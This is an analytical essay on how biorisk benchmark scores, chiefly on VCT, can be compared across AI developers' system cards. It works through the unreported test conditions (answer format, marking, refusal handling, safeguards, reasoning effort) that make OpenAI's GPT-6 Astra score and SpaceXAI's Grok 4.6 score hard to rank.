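Ho and Berg of Epoch AI argue that benchmarks are the only biorisk evaluations whose results can easily be compared numerically over time and across laboratories. In mid-2025 benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others were private. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial of how much a model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4 overall, but outsiders couldn't tell how it would have done in that trial.

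Ho and Berg are right that a benchmark makes it possible to compare models. Any organisation with access to VCT can run it on any available model, while repeating Anthropic's trial would require new participants, the same scoring rubric and Anthropic's cooperation. But much of this advantage is lost when developers run VCT in different formats, as o3's two scores show.

Ho and Berg's chart of benchmark results avoids this problem for VCT because they took all its VCT data from the paper that introduced the test. For some other benchmarks, such as ProtocolQA, they combined results from research papers with results from Anthropic's system card. Their claim is strongest for scores that come from a single source.

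Ho and Berg also see an incentive for laboratories to test too little or report low scores, because finding a dangerous capability would oblige them to add protections. They suggest that readers might trust outside testers more, such as SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organisation RAND. But outsiders tested less often than developers did. The UK institute compared five models in May 2024, and RAND's analyses covered more than 30, though some of these comparisons didn't name the models.

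Outside testers may also lack access to a model before its release, and a company may find it simpler to run the tests itself. SecureBio has reduced these problems in 2026. It had access to GPT-5.5 for a week before release, and its dashboard names the models and adds new ones. SecureBio's results are therefore a better starting point than system cards for ranking companies on VCT, though system cards are still useful for models SecureBio hasn't tested.

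### GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 compared

Readers can compare VCT scores from two system cards only if both developers state which questions they used, how the model answered, how they marked the answers and how they handled refusals. Both also have to describe the tools, reasoning effort and number of runs. For example, readers need all of these details to compare OpenAI's 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra with SpaceXAI's 67.4% for Grok 4.6.

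| Condition | GPT-6 Astra, 55.78% | Grok 4.6, 67.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 322 | Not stated; the score fits one run of 322 |
| Answer format | Multiple-response | Not stated |
| Marking | Exact match | Not stated |
| Refusals | A separate score of 63.11% counts them as correct | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Model trained to refuse | Production safeguards removed |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated |
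| Reasoning effort | Not stated for this test | High |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |

If every test condition that SpaceXAI doesn't report matches OpenAI's, Grok 4.6 leads by 11.6 points on 322 questions. The margin of error for this difference is about 7.5 points if the models' results are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to miss the same questions, so Grok 4.6 would be clearly ahead.

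Refusals could explain most of that lead. Astra appears to have refused about 7% of the questions and got about 60% of the others right. Grok 4.6's score is about seven points above that 60%, a gap roughly the size of the margin. With OpenAI's upper bound for Astra, the gap is 4.3 points.

A difference in answer format could reverse the order of Grok 4.6 and Astra. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 24 and 15 points lower in the multiple-response format than in the single-select one, and both drops are larger than Grok 4.6's 11.6-point lead. If Grok 4.6 was tested in the single-select format and would lose as many points in the multiple-response one, it would score about 43% or 52%, below Astra. These figures are not estimates of its real score, because the loss differs between models.

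Giving credit for partly correct selections could have a similar effect, since it raised o3's score on SATA-BENCH by 32 points. If SpaceXAI did this, it could account for most or all of Grok 4.6's lead.

The effects of different tools or reasoning effort are harder to quantify, because neither company reports how much they change its VCT score. SpaceXAI could remove the largest uncertainties by adding the answer format and the marking rule to its card. SecureBio could run both models without safeguards, which would also deal with refusals, and publish the margin of error for the difference between their scores.
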